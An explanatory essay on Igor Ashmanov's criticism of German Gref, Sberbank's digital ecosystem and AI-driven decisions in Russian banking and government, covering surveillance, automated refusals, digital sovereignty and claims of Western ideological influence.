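# Igor Ashmanov's critique of German Gref, Sberbank and "digital transformation"

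## Who Ashmanov and Gref are, and what Sberbank set out to become

Igor Ashmanov, born in Moscow in 1962, is a Russian entrepreneur who sells AI and language software and publicly warns about the dangers of depending on digital technology. German Gref runs Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, which the state controls. For most of a decade, Gref has urged both the bank and the government to rebuild around software and data. The two men disagree about the bank's role as a supplier of nearly every service a person might want, about AI in public administration, and about the Western corporate ideas that some critics see behind both.

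### Three terms and one customer

People on all sides of this argument use its main terms loosely, so an example helps. An imaginary Sberbank customer pays for a coffee with her phone in the morning, orders groceries at lunch, and talks to a doctor by video about a sore throat in the evening.

Digitalization means moving services, records and decisions onto computer systems. A coffee purchase is recorded in a database, a shop takes orders through an app, and a doctor's notes go into a file that another doctor can open. None of this requires a bank to own the shop or the clinic. The clinic could hire its own programmers to do the work and remain the same clinic.

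Digital transformation is the management doctrine that an organisation should rebuild itself around data and software, rather than only computerise the work it already does. For our customer, this means the bank also treats her payment as information about her, which it can use to decide what to offer her next or whether to lend to her.

In *Технологическая трансформация* ("Technological Transformation"), a slide presentation from his time as Sberbank's technology chief, David Rafalovsky gave the engineering reasons for the change. The old systems were unreliable and made it slow and expensive to launch a new product, equipment was underused, and data was scattered and of low quality. The remedy was a single digital platform for a bank that by then had 38,000 IT staff, 145,000 servers and more than 120 petabytes of data. Any large firm has most of these complaints about its old computers,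 but the doctrine of digital transformation adds the conclusion that the firm should become a different kind of firm.

An ecosystem, in this sense, is a set of services, such as payments, groceries and medical care, that one company offers under a single customer account. *Цифровая банковская экосистема* ("The Digital Banking Ecosystem"), a set of slides by Grevtsev, a master's student at Moscow's Higher School of Economics, lists deposits and loans for the twentieth-century bank. For the twenty-first-century bank it adds food, entertainment, health care, housing, parcels, cars, jobs, phone calls, transport and study. Grevtsev gave the potential audience as Sberbank's 96.3 million active clients, which partly explains why the word "ecosystem" worries people. In *Экосистемы* ("Ecosystems"), the Bank of Russia, the country's central bank, asked the public in April 2021 how it should regulate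 such companies.

### Gref, from minister to banker

Gref was Russia's economy minister from 2000 to 2007. His move to Sberbank was abrupt, according to *The portrait of German Gref, Russia’s most liberal kleptocrat*, a hostile profile by the investigative outlet Proekt. In its account, Gref was at a gathering in Moscow in September 2007 when the presidential administration called, and he left to see Vladimir Putin and returned an hour later, no longer a minister. He took over the bank that autumn and has run it ever since.

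Gref remained involved in government policy. Gelman (2019) counted him as a major proponent of digitalization among Russia's leaders, and recalled that he proclaimed the slogan "Government as a Platform" in January 2018 at the Gaidar Forum, an annual conference. Gelman put the expected funding of the national digitalization programme at more than $25 billion by 2024. In August 2019, Gaaze (2019) described a planned council to oversee experiments with AI and anonymised state data. Gref was to sit on it with the mayor of Moscow, two Kremlin representatives and only one member of the cabinet.

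Gref was also known for his predictions about the future. In October 2017 the Russian press quoted him as saying that the bank did not need programmers and was fighting them. He had already announced that lawyers would soon be unnecessary. Firsov (2017), in *Футуристы в бизнесе. Как формируется публичный образ Германа Грефа* ("Futurists in Business"), a Forbes column on Gref's public image, argued that his reputation had come to rest on this visionary role, but acknowledged that it was not yet clear what he meant by the remark about programmers. Judging by Rafalovsky's 38,000 IT staff, the bank does not seem to have taken its fight against programmers very far.

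### From "I don't believe in banks" to a billion dollars a year

A convenient starting point for the change at Sberbank is 14 December 2017, when Gref told investors in London, "I don't believe in banks," and added that anyone who wanted a bank built should go to another team. The Moscow Times' *This Russian Doomsayer Doesn't Believe in Banks, But He Runs One* (2017) gave two reasons. Some European central banks had pushed interest rates below zero, which squeezed the margin between what banks pay for money and what they charge for it. Startups were also taking customers from traditional banks with services that earned fees. Gref saw this as a future danger for Sberbank, which was doing well and expected to make $17 billion in profit by 2020.

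Sberbank relaunched as Sber on 24 September 2020, dropping the word "bank" from its brand. *Russia's Sberbank Unveils Sweeping Transformation Into Tech Company* (Cordell, 2020) described a presentation in the style of Apple's product launches, at which Gref showed a smart screen, speakers, a TV box and a "family" of virtual assistants. Transform magazine gave an explanation that closely matched what Gref had told the investors, which was that technology upstarts were taking the profitable services and that a bank that did not change would become a kind of utility with shrinking margins.

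That is a respectable business argument, and plenty of bankers elsewhere have made it, but Sberbank stood out for its size. The bank dates from 1841, and Transform magazine put its customers at 97 million, about two-thirds of Russia's 145 million people. The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*, a conversation with Rafalovsky, put the figure above 100 million, with some 14,000 branches. Unlike an ordinary technology startup, which has to find its users, Sberbank already had most of the country as customers.

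A year after the relaunch, Gref told reporters that Sberbank could in theory sell parts of its ecosystem if customers proved less keen than expected, according to Interfax's *Gref* (2021). He said that the ecosystem was only beginning to develop and that joining its parts was not straightforward, though he thought things were going well enough.

At a conference on 19 November 2025, Putin asked whether Sberbank planned to invest in satellites. Gref answered that the bank was spending about $1 billion a year on AI, which he called "an extremely expensive toy", and had little left for anything else. According to The Moscow Times' *Sberbank Using AI to Cut 20% of Staff by End of 2025* (2025), he then announced that the bank would lay off a fifth of its employees by the end of the year, after using AI systems to identify the "inefficient" ones. In February 2026 he said that AI already made 99.9%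 of the bank's decisions in its dealings with individuals, according to Interfax's *All banking processes could be transferred to AI going forward* (2026).

Gref's forecast for banks has hardly changed since London, but his reasons have. In September 2026 he told the Moscow Startup Summit that banking in its familiar form would not last long because AI would take over more and more of its functions, according to Life.ru's *Цифровой рубль и кредиты за семь минут* (2026) ("The Digital Rouble and Loans in Seven Minutes"). In one of the two futures he sketched, reported in Prime's *Греф привел два сценария будущего для банков* (2026) ("Gref Gave Two Scenarios for the Future of Banks"), the central bank has AI and a digital rouble, meaning money that it issues itself in electronic form. He had worried about startups in 2017, but now the competitor might be the state. That fits his call in October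 for the state not to smother companies' incentives to innovate, which Kommersant's *Греф призвал государство не подавлять стимулы компаний к инновациям* (2026) reported from a discussion of how far government should go in providing digital services.

### Ashmanov's career

Ashmanov began his career in AI. He studied mathematics at Moscow State University, specialising in abstract algebra, and after graduating in 1983 joined the Dorodnitsyn Computing Centre, where he built a system for holding a conversation in ordinary language. In 1987 he joined the team behind ORFO, a Russian spell checker. Most of that team, including its leader, left for the United States around the time of the failed coup of August 1991, but Ashmanov stayed and took over the project. IBM licensed ORFO in 1992, and Microsoft chose it for the Russian edition of Office in 1994.

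After a few years of making electronic dictionaries at his own company, MediaLingua, Ashmanov joined Rambler, a web portal with its own search engine, in 1999 as head of software development. He rose to chief operating officer and left in May 2001. Rambler changed hands three times during his year and a half there, and none of the new owners was interested in developing the search engine. He wrote a book about his time there, *Life Inside a Bubble*, which sold very well.

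Ashmanov & Partners, founded in 2001, helps companies rank higher in search results and market themselves online. Ashmanov and his wife, the IT entrepreneur Natalya Kaspersky, founded Nanosemantics in 2005. It makes chatbots, virtual assistants, speech recognition and computer vision. Invest in Regions' *Key conclusions*, a digest of a panel discussion, also lists Ashmanov as general director of Kribrum, a firm that monitors social media.

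Ashmanov has also held many public roles. He has served in working groups on the digital economy at the presidential administration and the communications ministry, and on a similar council at the State Duma, the lower house of parliament. In 2012 he became a co-chair of the Great Fatherland Party. He has lectured on big data and information warfare at two military academies.

He has also been a member of the Human Rights Council, the president's advisory body on civil society and human rights. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Head of Russia’s Human Rights Council condemns Yandex voice assistants* (2024) names him as a member in May 2024. He may no longer be one, because Putin changed the membership in December 2025. The Moscow Times' *Putin Adds War Supporters to Russia’s Human Rights Council* (2025) notes that critics have long faulted the Council for failing to challenge Putin, as he replaced awkward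 members with friendlier ones. The Council does have some influence on digital policy. TASS reported that Putin told the government to consider its draft concept on human rights in the digital space. The drafters thought the concept could lead to a Digital Code and strengthen Russia's digital sovereignty, meaning the state's control over the technology the country depends on.

### What Ashmanov stands to gain

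Ashmanov's companies sell AI, chatbots and data analysis, so he has a financial interest in how Russia digitalizes. One of them, Nanosemantics, lists Sberbank as a client, along with VTB (another big state bank), the telecoms company Rostelecom and the Ministry of Health.

Like Sberbank, it also makes voice assistants. From 2014 it helped develop Lexy, a household assistant similar to Amazon's Alexa, and in August 2019 news came that it would help build an open platform for voice assistants with 300 million roubles (about $4.6 million) from a state technology programme. Thirteen months later Gref presented Sberbank's own family of assistants. It is unclear whether the two companies ever competed for the same customers, but Sberbank had far more money to spend. Its yearly AI budget, as Gref gave it in 2025, is about two hundred times the size of that grant.

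Ashmanov's commercial interest may favor some of his demands and not others. A cynic would say that he is a small supplier complaining about a much larger company that has entered his market. But he sells chatbots to ministries and banks, so he would lose business if they heeded a call for restraint and bought fewer of them. He would benefit from a call to buy Russian, because Nanosemantics has built software that runs on Russian-made Elbrus processors and the Russian operating system Astra Linux, and it has two speech products in the official register of domestic software.

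### What Ashmanov has said, and when

It is unclear when Ashmanov first criticised Gref or Sberbank by name. The remarks that can be traced to him are about digital technology in general, and some are hard to date.

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Russia: Businesses discuss human rights issues related to digital technology* describes an undated online round table that the Human Rights Council held at the Moscow press centre of TASS, the state news agency. Valery Fadeyev, who has headed the Council since 2019, listed harms that included online bullying, surveillance, fraud and censorship by commercial companies. To reduce the risks, he proposed a special commission with human rights as its main concern. The account also names Ashmanov, as head of Ashmanov & Partners. At another undated event, a panel summarised by Invest in Regions, Ashmanov warned that "the more dependent we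 are, the greater the danger" and that an attacker could disable nearly every phone in Russia in a day.

Ashmanov's earliest remark with a firm date is from May 2024 and was aimed at Yandex, the Russian search and technology company. Fadeyev had complained that Yandex's voice assistants dodged political questions. Ashmanov agreed, pointing out that companies were marketing the assistants as companions for children, and said, "A child should have only one answer." He wanted the same for teenagers learning history. Alexander Kraynov, who directs AI development at Yandex, replied that silence was the safest course, since a wrong answer would probably get the product banned. Ashmanov wanted the assistant to answer such questions and wanted somebody to decide beforehand what it would tell a child, so he was not simply asking for less technology or less control over it.

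The most recent text is a two-part interview Ashmanov gave to the Russian news site Nakanune.RU. The second part, online by July 2026, covers website blocking, VPNs, deepfakes, AI and digitalization. In the headline, *Ашманов: Мы не догоним США в сфере ИИ, нужны асимметричные действия*, Ashmanov says that Russia will not catch up with the United States in AI and needs "asymmetric" measures instead. Three months later, Gref promised that in 2027 Sberbank would show how to develop "the whole technology stack", according to Prime's *Сбербанк в 2027 году покажет, как можно развивать весь технологический стек* (2026).

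## The objections to bank ecosystems and to AI in government

Ashmanov was criticising digitalization in September 2020, the month of Sberbank's relaunch and before his 2024 remarks about Yandex. At the Human Rights Council's online round table that month, he called for a right to stop using digital technology altogether. "Without a smartphone, we literally become stripped of our rights," he said, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. He also attacked an experiment in Perm, a city near the Urals, where commercial companies had put cameras and tracking systems in schools in the name of preventing shootings. He argued that schoolchildren need personal space and that the measures "violate a whole list of human rights."

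He went further a month later, at a Council conference on human rights during the Covid pandemic. The BEARR Trust's *Russia: HRC warns of risk of digital discrimination* (2020) reports his complaint that government bodies were "enthusiastically digitalising everything and everyone" and that the government had many "evangelists" of total digitalization. He warned that tracking people would lead to judging them, and in the end to "social ratings". He wanted a digital code, a body of law that would protect privacy, online identity and the right to stay out of the digital world.

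Neither account records Ashmanov mentioning Gref, Sberbank or bank ecosystems. He named none of the evangelists and placed them inside the government, though Gref, with his slogan about government as a platform, is an obvious candidate. The case against the bank's ecosystem therefore applies Ashmanov's general argument, and he might make it somewhat differently himself.

### Applying the argument to a bank

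Critics of ecosystems usually object first to how much one company can learn about its customers. The imaginary Sberbank customer has told a single firm what she spends, what she eats and that her throat hurts. Ashmanov is not on record as making this objection to Sberbank. His recorded argument is about what happens after somebody has collected the data. He argues, roughly, that people cannot really refuse to be part of the system, because they need a smartphone to exercise their ordinary rights, and that whoever tracks them will sooner or later start to grade them. The law has fallen behind, he says, so little prevents this.

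Banks have always graded people, so the step from tracking to grading seems odd when the tracker is a bank. Lenders have to judge who will repay a loan, and most borrowers have learned to live with credit scores. The problem would arise if the score used information that customers gave for some other purpose. For example, a bank could raise a customer's interest rate because she had been calling the doctor every week. An ecosystem makes this technically easy, because the same account connects her to the doctor and the lender. It is unclear whether Sberbank does anything like this, since Gref's public figures about AI decisions leave out which data the AI uses.

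Cameras provide better evidence. OVD-Info, a Russian human rights group, reports that Moscow requires shopping centres and nightclubs to send their video to a data centre that the police can use. It says the authorities use facial recognition to investigate crimes, but also to prosecute people for political reasons and to find men for military mobilisation. This supports Ashmanov's view that tracking gives power over the person tracked, although the police gained that power from cameras that nightclubs presumably installed to deal with fights and thefts. In Veridica's *The Surveillance State*, the investigative journalist Andrey Zakharov describes how data leads to criminal cases and argues that the system works mainly through fear.

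Because the state controls Sberbank, who can ask Gref for the data may matter more than what he would do with it.

Sberbank reportedly collected 36 million face records and did not pass about 6 million of them to the Unified Biometric System, the state database of face images and voice samples used to identify people. Millions of customers may have objected and had their wishes respected, or the bank may have been keeping a stock of its own. People who mainly fear companies will want the state to have all the records, while those who mainly fear the state will be glad that some were withheld. Ashmanov gives reasons for both fears but does not settle who should hold the data.

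The Bank of Russia is less worried. In RIA Novosti's *За биометрией будущее, считают в Центробанке* (2026) ("Biometrics Is the Future, the Central Bank Believes"), its deputy chair Zulfiya Kakhrumanova calls biometrics the most secure way of identifying people. She may well be right about fraud, since guessing a password is easier than faking a face. But customers can't change their faces as they can a leaked password, so it matters more who stores the facial data and how many copies exist.

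### Does anyone control the ecosystems?

Ashmanov's reported complaint is milder than the claim that the owners of ecosystems answer to nobody, which would be too strong. Sberbank needs a banking licence, and the central bank that supervises it took an early interest in its new business. In its 2021 consultation on ecosystems, the Bank of Russia invited readers to suggest questions it had missed. That year its governor, Elvira Nabiullina, told a financial congress that ecosystems were powerful enough to affect the real economy as well as finance, by changing how consumers behave and how goods reach them, according to Pominov (2026), a columnist for a Russian banking magazine.

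Unlike Nabiullina, who was worried about markets, Ashmanov is worried about people. A regulator could stop a bank from favouring its own grocery service and still let it combine a customer's grocery orders with her loan file. The Human Rights Council raised a similar concern about people in its draft concept on digital rights, warning that digital development was far outpacing the laws meant to protect citizens, according to TASS.

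Ashmanov evidently thought the gap remained in December 2025, when he told Putin at a meeting of the Council that regulation of AI was lacking. Putin more or less agreed, but did not commit to a specific measure. In TASS's *AI is double-edged sword*, he says that something should be done, "but no one knows exactly what to do." He adds that Russia would lose everything it cares about if it refused to use such tools, and could lose it just as surely if it used them thoughtlessly.

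The remedy also has a problem, because a digital code would come from the Russian state, which runs the police cameras and wants the biometric database. Veridica's *Putin is stomping on the online freedom*, an opinion piece, warns that messaging, payments, public services and identification could gradually merge into one ecosystem that gives the state far more leverage over citizens' communications. Its example is MAX, a messenger the state promotes, not anything Gref has built. If that is the danger, a code that restricted only companies would leave most of it unaddressed.

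Ashmanov's record on state control is mixed. In its account of a forum on online anonymity, HSE University contrasts him with Anton Gorelkin, who argued that law-abiding citizens do not need to be anonymous. But Novaya Gazeta Europe reported that Ashmanov also wanted voice assistants to give children a single answer. He seems to want the state to know less about people but have more say over what machines tell them. One can hold both views, but anyone who holds the second has to place a good deal of trust in whoever writes the answers.

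### Convenience and competition

Alexander Khinshtein, then chairman of the Duma's committee on information policy, answered such objections on a panel with Ashmanov by saying that most people could no longer imagine life without services that made things easier. Ashmanov called the result "a ridiculous digital obesity" and suggested that its defenders were adults excusing their own addictions, according to Invest in Regions.

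That is not a very good answer to Khinshtein. Some people surely do use their phones too much, but wanting a loan without spending an afternoon in a queue is not an addiction. Life.ru's headline about Gref's September 2026 speech included "loans in seven minutes", which would appeal to a borrower who needs to fix a broken boiler.

Ashmanov's remark about smartphones is a stronger answer. Each convenient service makes it a little harder to live without a phone, even for someone who never wanted one. If a clinic takes bookings through an app because most patients prefer it, it may stop answering the telephone for the rest. The app is better for some people and worse for others, so counting satisfied users does not settle whether anyone should have a right to refuse it.

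Competition is a better reply to the fear that one firm will know everything. With several ecosystems in the market, the customer can buy groceries from one and bank with another, so that neither sees her whole life. This takes effort, and discounts will usually push her towards using just one. Voitov and Polyakov (2022), in *Prospects of Ecosystems Development in the Russian Consumer Market*, proposed a way to estimate ecosystems' share of consumer spending from company data and official statistics, and a test for distinguishing advanced ecosystems from emerging ones.

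Gref himself says that the market is unfair, but to Sberbank. "Marketplaces are still not regulated in our country," he complained, according to Interfax's *Russian marketplaces circumvent competition, primarily in terms of taxation* (2025). He said that these online shopping platforms had a tax advantage over their competitors, which Sberbank put at 1.5 trillion roubles, and that the state should place them in a normal competitive environment. The complaint is awkward because Sberbank entered what Cordell called the "lucrative Big Tech sector" with the state as its main shareholder. Still, it shows that Gref does not oppose all regulation. Equal taxes would not improve privacy, however, and companies whose ecosystems compete fiercely may each want to know more about their customers.

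### What changes when AI decides for an official

Ashmanov's recorded complaints about government are that officials digitalize too eagerly and that there are no adequate rules for AI. He is not on record with a detailed theory of how AI should or should not make administrative decisions. But his warning about social ratings raises the practical questions of who answers for a decision, how a citizen can appeal it, and what an official can still check.

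There is a serious case for letting computers decide more. *Регуляторное взаимодействие власти, бизнеса и общества* ("Regulatory Interaction between Government, Business and Society"), a set of slides from the Higher School of Economics (2025), describes an "old" state in which people govern and punish other people, automation is minimal, and decisions are mostly subjective even though laws and regulations set their logic. A computer can apply one rule to everybody, so the outcome need not depend on which clerk handles a form or whether the clerk is related to the applicant.

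A written rule has that advantage. If a program refuses an applicant because her income is 500 roubles over the limit, the official can see the limit, compare it with her payslip and correct a mistake. Many AI systems instead learn from thousands of past cases and give each new applicant a score, and the official may not know which facts produced it. He can overrule the score, but he then has to defend his decision to his superiors, whereas nobody will blame him for agreeing with the system. After a few hundred cases he will probably stop checking. He may still be legally responsible, while the supplier says its software only gave a recommendation.

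Moscow offered a preview in 2020, using fairly simple technology. The city's Social Monitoring app tracked Covid patients through their phones and asked them for selfies to prove that they were at home. The BEARR Trust reports that many residents complained about the app and about unreasonable fines. Fadeyev acknowledged many mistakes but said that the authorities had responded efficiently and dealt with tens of thousands of claims. It counts in the government's favour that people could appeal and that officials responded. But residents had to make those tens of thousands of claims, and an ill person who lacked the energy to complain would have paid the fine.

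Gref was due to sit on the 2019 council overseeing AI experiments with anonymised state data. Removing names gives people only limited protection, because a few details (a birth date, a street, three children) can be enough to identify someone. Sberbank already holds names, addresses and payments for most of the country, so it is unusually well placed to match the data to individuals. There is no sign that Gref wanted the seat for this purpose, but an overseer should preferably not be the person best able to misuse the data. The same caution applies to Ashmanov, who has advised the state on digital policy while selling it chatbots.

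Some of the experiments went ahead. Federal Law No. 123 of April 2020 set up a five-year trial of special rules for AI in Moscow, starting that July. It is unclear whether the council ever met as planned, with Gref on it. By June 2025 the government had set up a Centre for Artificial Intelligence Development under a deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko. According to www1.ru's *The Center for Artificial Intelligence Development under the Government of Russia* (2025), the centre coordinates the introduction of AI in public administration and the economy, seeks to cut costs and remove barriers, and collects feedback through Gosuslugi, the state services portal. This feedback can help improve services, but it will not get refused applicants their money.

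The push has continued since. In February 2026 a State Council commission discussed a national plan for generative AI, which produces text or images, and its chairman wanted the regions to propose successful projects for others to copy, according to the Institute of the Information Society's *IIS representative participated in a meeting of the State Council Commission* (2026). Research on the consequences is at an earlier stage. In *Внедрение искусственного интеллекта в электронные государственные сервисы* ("Introducing AI into Electronic State Services"), Belyi and Chugunov (2025) described their article as groundwork for studying how AI would probably change institutions and politics.

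### A refused loan and a refused benefit

Gref said at a Public Administration Congress in February 2026 that AI makes 99.9% of Sberbank's decisions about individuals. Given the venue, it is natural to ask whether a government could do the same. He put the share for companies at about 75%, excluding two products. The cost of risk (what the bank loses on bad loans) was 60% lower than with manual decisions, according to Interfax.

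That number is impressive, but it measures only one kind of mistake. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 applicants would fail to repay. A human loan officer approves 800 people, including 30 of the bad payers, so 3.75% of the loans go wrong. A computer also approves 800 but includes only 12 bad payers, so 1.5% go wrong, which is 60% lower. The officer turns away 180 people who would have repaid, and the computer turns away 162, so nearly everybody is better off.

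Suppose a stricter computer approves only 400 people, including 6 bad payers. Its failure rate is also 1.5%, so its owner could announce the same 60% improvement, but it has turned away 556 people who would have repaid. Gref's figure is the same for both computers because it covers only people who got loans.

A bank has a good reason to avoid refusing reliable borrowers, since each refusal loses it income. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that Sberbank's AI wrongly refuses a customer a loan. She can apply to VTB, which would be happy to have her, and if this happens often enough, Sberbank will notice the missing profit. Now suppose a government AI wrongly refuses her a child benefit. She has no other government to apply to, and the ministry saves money by its mistake. If the ministry judges its system by how much it has cut wrongful payments, as a bank judges its own by how much it has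 cut losses, the mistake may even look like progress.

A borrower has no right to a loan, and if one bank refuses her, another may use the same credit history and refuse her for the same reason. A parent who meets the conditions for a benefit is entitled to it and can take the ministry to court if it refuses. The citizen therefore has stronger legal rights than the borrower, but she is in a weaker position in practice unless she can find out why the computer refused her and get a person to review the decision.

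Article 16 of Russia's personal data law offers some protection. It forbids organisations to make decisions with legal consequences for a person by automated processing alone, unless the person consents in writing or a federal law allows it. The organisation must explain how it reaches such decisions and consider an objection within thirty days. But a bank can include the consent in the papers a borrower signs, and parliament can pass a law allowing automated decisions on state benefits without the applicant's consent. The protection is therefore weakest for benefit applicants, who cannot turn to another provider. Ashmanov's call for a digital code is most persuasive here, though he did not present it in these terms.

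Gref concedes some limits to automation. The two exempted products and the remaining quarter of decisions about companies still need people, though he told the same congress that he could see no banking function that would escape automation within five years. In October 2026 he promised to keep the bank's branches because Russians were not ready to give them up entirely, according to CNews's *Греф объяснил, зачем Сбербанку отделения банка несмотря на всю цифровизацию* (2026) ("Gref Explained Why Sberbank Needs Branches Despite All the Digitalization").

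This meets part of Ashmanov's demand, since a customer without a smartphone can still walk in and talk to somebody. But Gref keeps the branches because customers still want them, and he could close them once enough customers changed their minds. Ashmanov asked for a right that would protect even the last customer who wanted one. The idea has some standing among Russian lawyers. Mikhail Fedotov, Fadeyev's predecessor as head of the Human Rights Council, surveyed experts about it in *The Right to Refuse from Digital Technologies* (2024).

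## The claim that digital transformation is an imported Western ideology

Some Russian critics think that bankers and ministers are so keen to supply digital services because they have uncritically accepted a Western ideology. Ashmanov has come close to saying this. According to *Russia’s Ashmanov doctrine*, a hostile account by the advocacy group Promote Ukraine, he argued at a 2013 internet conference in Ukraine that foreign powers break a country's sovereignty by spreading information and then by a "substitution of ideology". In November 2018 he appeared on Den-TV, a nationalist internet channel, under the title "A New Round of Digital Colonization of Russia".

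Neither the 2013 remark nor the 2018 title mentions digital transformation or Gref. The full claim combines them with Ashmanov's 2020 complaint about "evangelists" of digitalization in government, and this connection is partly guesswork.

### Fashion or foreign interest

Calling digital transformation an ideology could mean that managers believe in it because other managers do. For example, a bank director might return from a conference and rename the departments "tribes" without anyone asking why they needed to change. To prove this, a critic would have to show that the bank had no problem for the new ideas to solve, or that it kept them after they failed.

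The word could also mean that the programme serves foreign interests. A critic who means this needs to show which foreigner gains and how, for example through a contract, a copy of the data or leverage over Russian decisions. A bank could waste a fortune on a fashionable but worthless programme with all the money staying in Russia. It could also become dependent on an American supplier by buying ordinary accounting software, which involves no ideology.

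Ashmanov seems to think the mistaken belief is that social problems can be solved by technical means. The headline of the first part of his July 2026 interview with Nakanune.RU attributes to him the view that the authorities are wrong to try this. The cameras in Perm's schools are a good example, since a camera does nothing about a pupil's reasons for wanting to shoot anyone.

That is a good criticism, but it doesn't depend on where the belief came from. Western writers have been making it for decades. Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron attacked Silicon Valley's faith in technology in their 1995 essay "The Californian Ideology", and Evgeny Morozov's 2013 book *To Save Everything, Click Here* popularised the word "solutionism" for the habit Ashmanov describes. If a Western origin discredited an idea, it would also discredit much of the case against digital transformation.

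### What Gref borrowed

The whole claim holds only if the ideas came from the West, Gref and Sberbank adopted them, and Russia is worse off as a result.

Much of the vocabulary did come from the West. Western consultancies were selling the doctrine in Russian by 2017, when Oliver Wyman, an American firm, published a report on financial services by Chavez and Lester (2017), *Состояние отрасли финансовых услуг в 2017 г.* ("The State of the Financial Services Industry in 2017"), with "Digital Transformation" in its subtitle. Gref's slogan "Government as a Platform" had been the title of an essay by the American publisher Tim O'Reilly several years earlier. When Gref began to reform Sberbank in 2007, he said that "we must prove that elephants can dance", according to Karasyuk (2013), in *Слон на танцполе* ("An Elephant on the Dance Floor"), a book about the reform. Louis Gerstner, who had rescued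 IBM in the 1990s, called his memoir *Who Says Elephants Can't Dance?*

Gref also sat on the board of trustees of the World Economic Forum, the Swiss organisation that runs the Davos meetings. Sberbank's cybersecurity subsidiary, BI.ZONE, ran an international training exercise called Cyber Polygon with the Forum's support. The Forum froze its relations with Russian organisations after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

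The management methods have more varied origins. Soon after Gref arrived, the bank introduced the Sberbank Production System, which adapted the Japanese carmaker Toyota's techniques for cutting waste and delay. Later it reorganised much of its staff along "agile" lines, in small mixed teams that release software in short steps. Agile takes its name from a manifesto that software developers wrote in Utah in 2001. The ecosystem, which worries critics most, is probably the least Western part of the programme, because the best-known models for putting payments, shopping and doctors under one account, Alipay and WeChat, are Chinese.

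Karasyuk's publisher says Sberbank inherited crowded queues, ferocious cashiers and antiquated technology from Soviet times. If a pensioner has to wait an hour to pay her electricity bill, a method that halves the wait is useful to her whether it comes from Japan or the United States.

The charge of following fashion is stronger against what Gref said in London in 2017. The Moscow Times gave negative interest rates as one reason, but those rates were European, and Russia's own key rate was then about 8%. Gref seems to have imported a European problem along with its remedy, although his other worry, about startups, made sense in Russia too. Firsov, puzzled by the remark about programmers, wondered whether Gref was thinking of AI that writes its own programs, as in a Viktor Pelevin novel. Still, fashion alone would not explain the lower loan losses that Gref has reported since.

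There is much less evidence for the charge of foreign interests. Gref's seat on a board in Switzerland shows that he had contacts there, and perhaps sympathies, but not that he took instructions. A critic would need to identify a decision that harmed Sberbank and benefited a foreign party because of those contacts. Foreign suppliers certainly earned money from Russian banks, as they did from banks nearly everywhere. In April 2022 the United States froze Sberbank's assets within its reach and barred Americans from dealing with the bank, which it would be unlikely to do to an instrument of its own influence.

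### Harm and dependence

Digital transformation might benefit Russia even if Gref had copied every idea from California. Ashmanov has a stronger argument about dependence, which is that somebody abroad can switch off something Russians need. In his 2013 talk he listed national payment systems among a country's defences, according to Promote Ukraine. In March 2014, Visa and Mastercard stopped serving cards from several Russian banks because of American sanctions, and Russia then set up its own system for processing card payments, the kind of precaution Ashmanov had recommended. When the two companies suspended their Russian business in 2022, that system kept cards already issued in Russia working in Russian shops.

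Visa can withdraw from Russia, but Sberbank needs no one's permission to keep using the agile method or Toyota's techniques once it has learned them. If the claim were Ashmanov's own, I would say its main weakness is that it extends a sound worry about foreign suppliers to foreign ideas, which don't give their authors the same power.

The timing also fits the claim poorly. Martynova and Shcherbovich (2024), in *Digital transformation in Russia*, describe a programme that began as a way to make public services more convenient and accessible but has since moved towards protecting state interests and controlling what citizens do online. They link this change to Russia's wider separation from the West. The surveillance that Ashmanov complains of therefore grew while Western influence was shrinking. Western ideas may still bear some blame, since a system built for convenience can be used for control,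 but the Russian government chose to use it that way.

### Gref against the state, and against Yandex

Gref has not always agreed with other technocrats, though talk of an imported ideology also suggests that they all want the same thing. In July 2025 he publicly doubted the need for the digital rouble, one of the state's main digital projects. He had a commercial reason to do so, because Sberbank can lend out the money in its customers' accounts but not digital roubles, which are held at the central bank.

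Gref was still arguing about the state's role in October 2026, when he discussed it with Deputy Prime Minister Grigorenko, Kommersant reported. He wanted clear boundaries between state and business, according to Prime. But he also said that the faster a state adopts innovations, the more advanced it is, and that Russia adapts fairly quickly, RIA Novosti reported. Ashmanov could fairly reply that Gref and the government share a faith in digitalization and disagree only about who will own the results. Their disagreement is evidence against a coordinated programme, but it doesn't show that their beliefs about digitalization differ.

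In a stranger dispute, Gref reportedly accused Yandex in July 2026 of building its AI model on a foreign one. Yandex had said in 2025 that it began training one of its models from Qwen, a free model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Gref was referring to something like this, the supposed Westerniser was criticising a rival for relying on foreign technology, and that technology was Chinese.

### Digital sovereignty

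Ashmanov's alternative is digital sovereignty, which he called "informational sovereignty" in 2013. Promote Ukraine describes an "information shield" made of Russian software, search engines, social networks and payment systems, with laws to protect them and a national ideology to unite people. It also describes an "information sword" of propaganda and cultural exports that would weaken other states' control over their own information. Ashmanov's plan would not make the country less digital, because the shield requires a high level of computerisation.

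The Kremlin already talks in much the same way. At the St Petersburg economic forum in June 2026, Putin said that a country's sovereignty depends on its AI, autonomous systems and platforms, according to Expert's *Как сохранить суверенитет и не стать цифровой периферией* (2026) ("How to Keep Sovereignty and Not Become a Digital Periphery"). Gref's promise to develop a whole technology stack fits this view. A believer in sovereignty could see Sberbank, with its Russian AI and smart speakers, as part of the country's defence.

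Pursuing digital sovereignty has drawbacks, some of which affect the companies it is supposed to help. Epifanova and Dietrich (2022), in *Russia’s Quest for Digital Sovereignty*, argue that the state seeks both technological independence and control of information, and that its treatment of the internet as a security matter is "fatal for innovation". Russia's technological independence is also incomplete. DFRLab's *Russia’s digital tech isolationism* (2024) found that Russian companies had done better with software than with hardware, and that the country was becoming more dependent on China.

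Ashmanov's remark in the July interview about not catching up with the United States suggests that he is realistic about this. According to BFM.ru's *Директор по развитию ИИ в «Яндексе»* (2026) ("Yandex's Director of AI Development"), speakers at a Russian security conference in September 2026 agreed that Russia was behind both the United States and China, and expected a shortage of computing power to widen the gap. Gref's billion dollars a year is a lot for a Russian bank, but the largest American technology companies spent more than $300 billion in 2025 on data centres and other investment. Kiselev's *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (2026) emphasises politics and the concentration of power in a small circle. If he is right, giving that circle more control over technology could make the problem worse.

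The "asymmetric" measures in Ashmanov's headline make sense for a country that cannot match its rival's spending. In Russian strategic language, an asymmetric response is a cheaper one of a different kind. For AI, that could mean building small specialised models that run on Russian processors, or keeping foreign models out. Specialised models might give a hospital in Perm a useful tool, while a ban would limit it to whatever Russian companies could offer.

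### Whose answer should a child hear?

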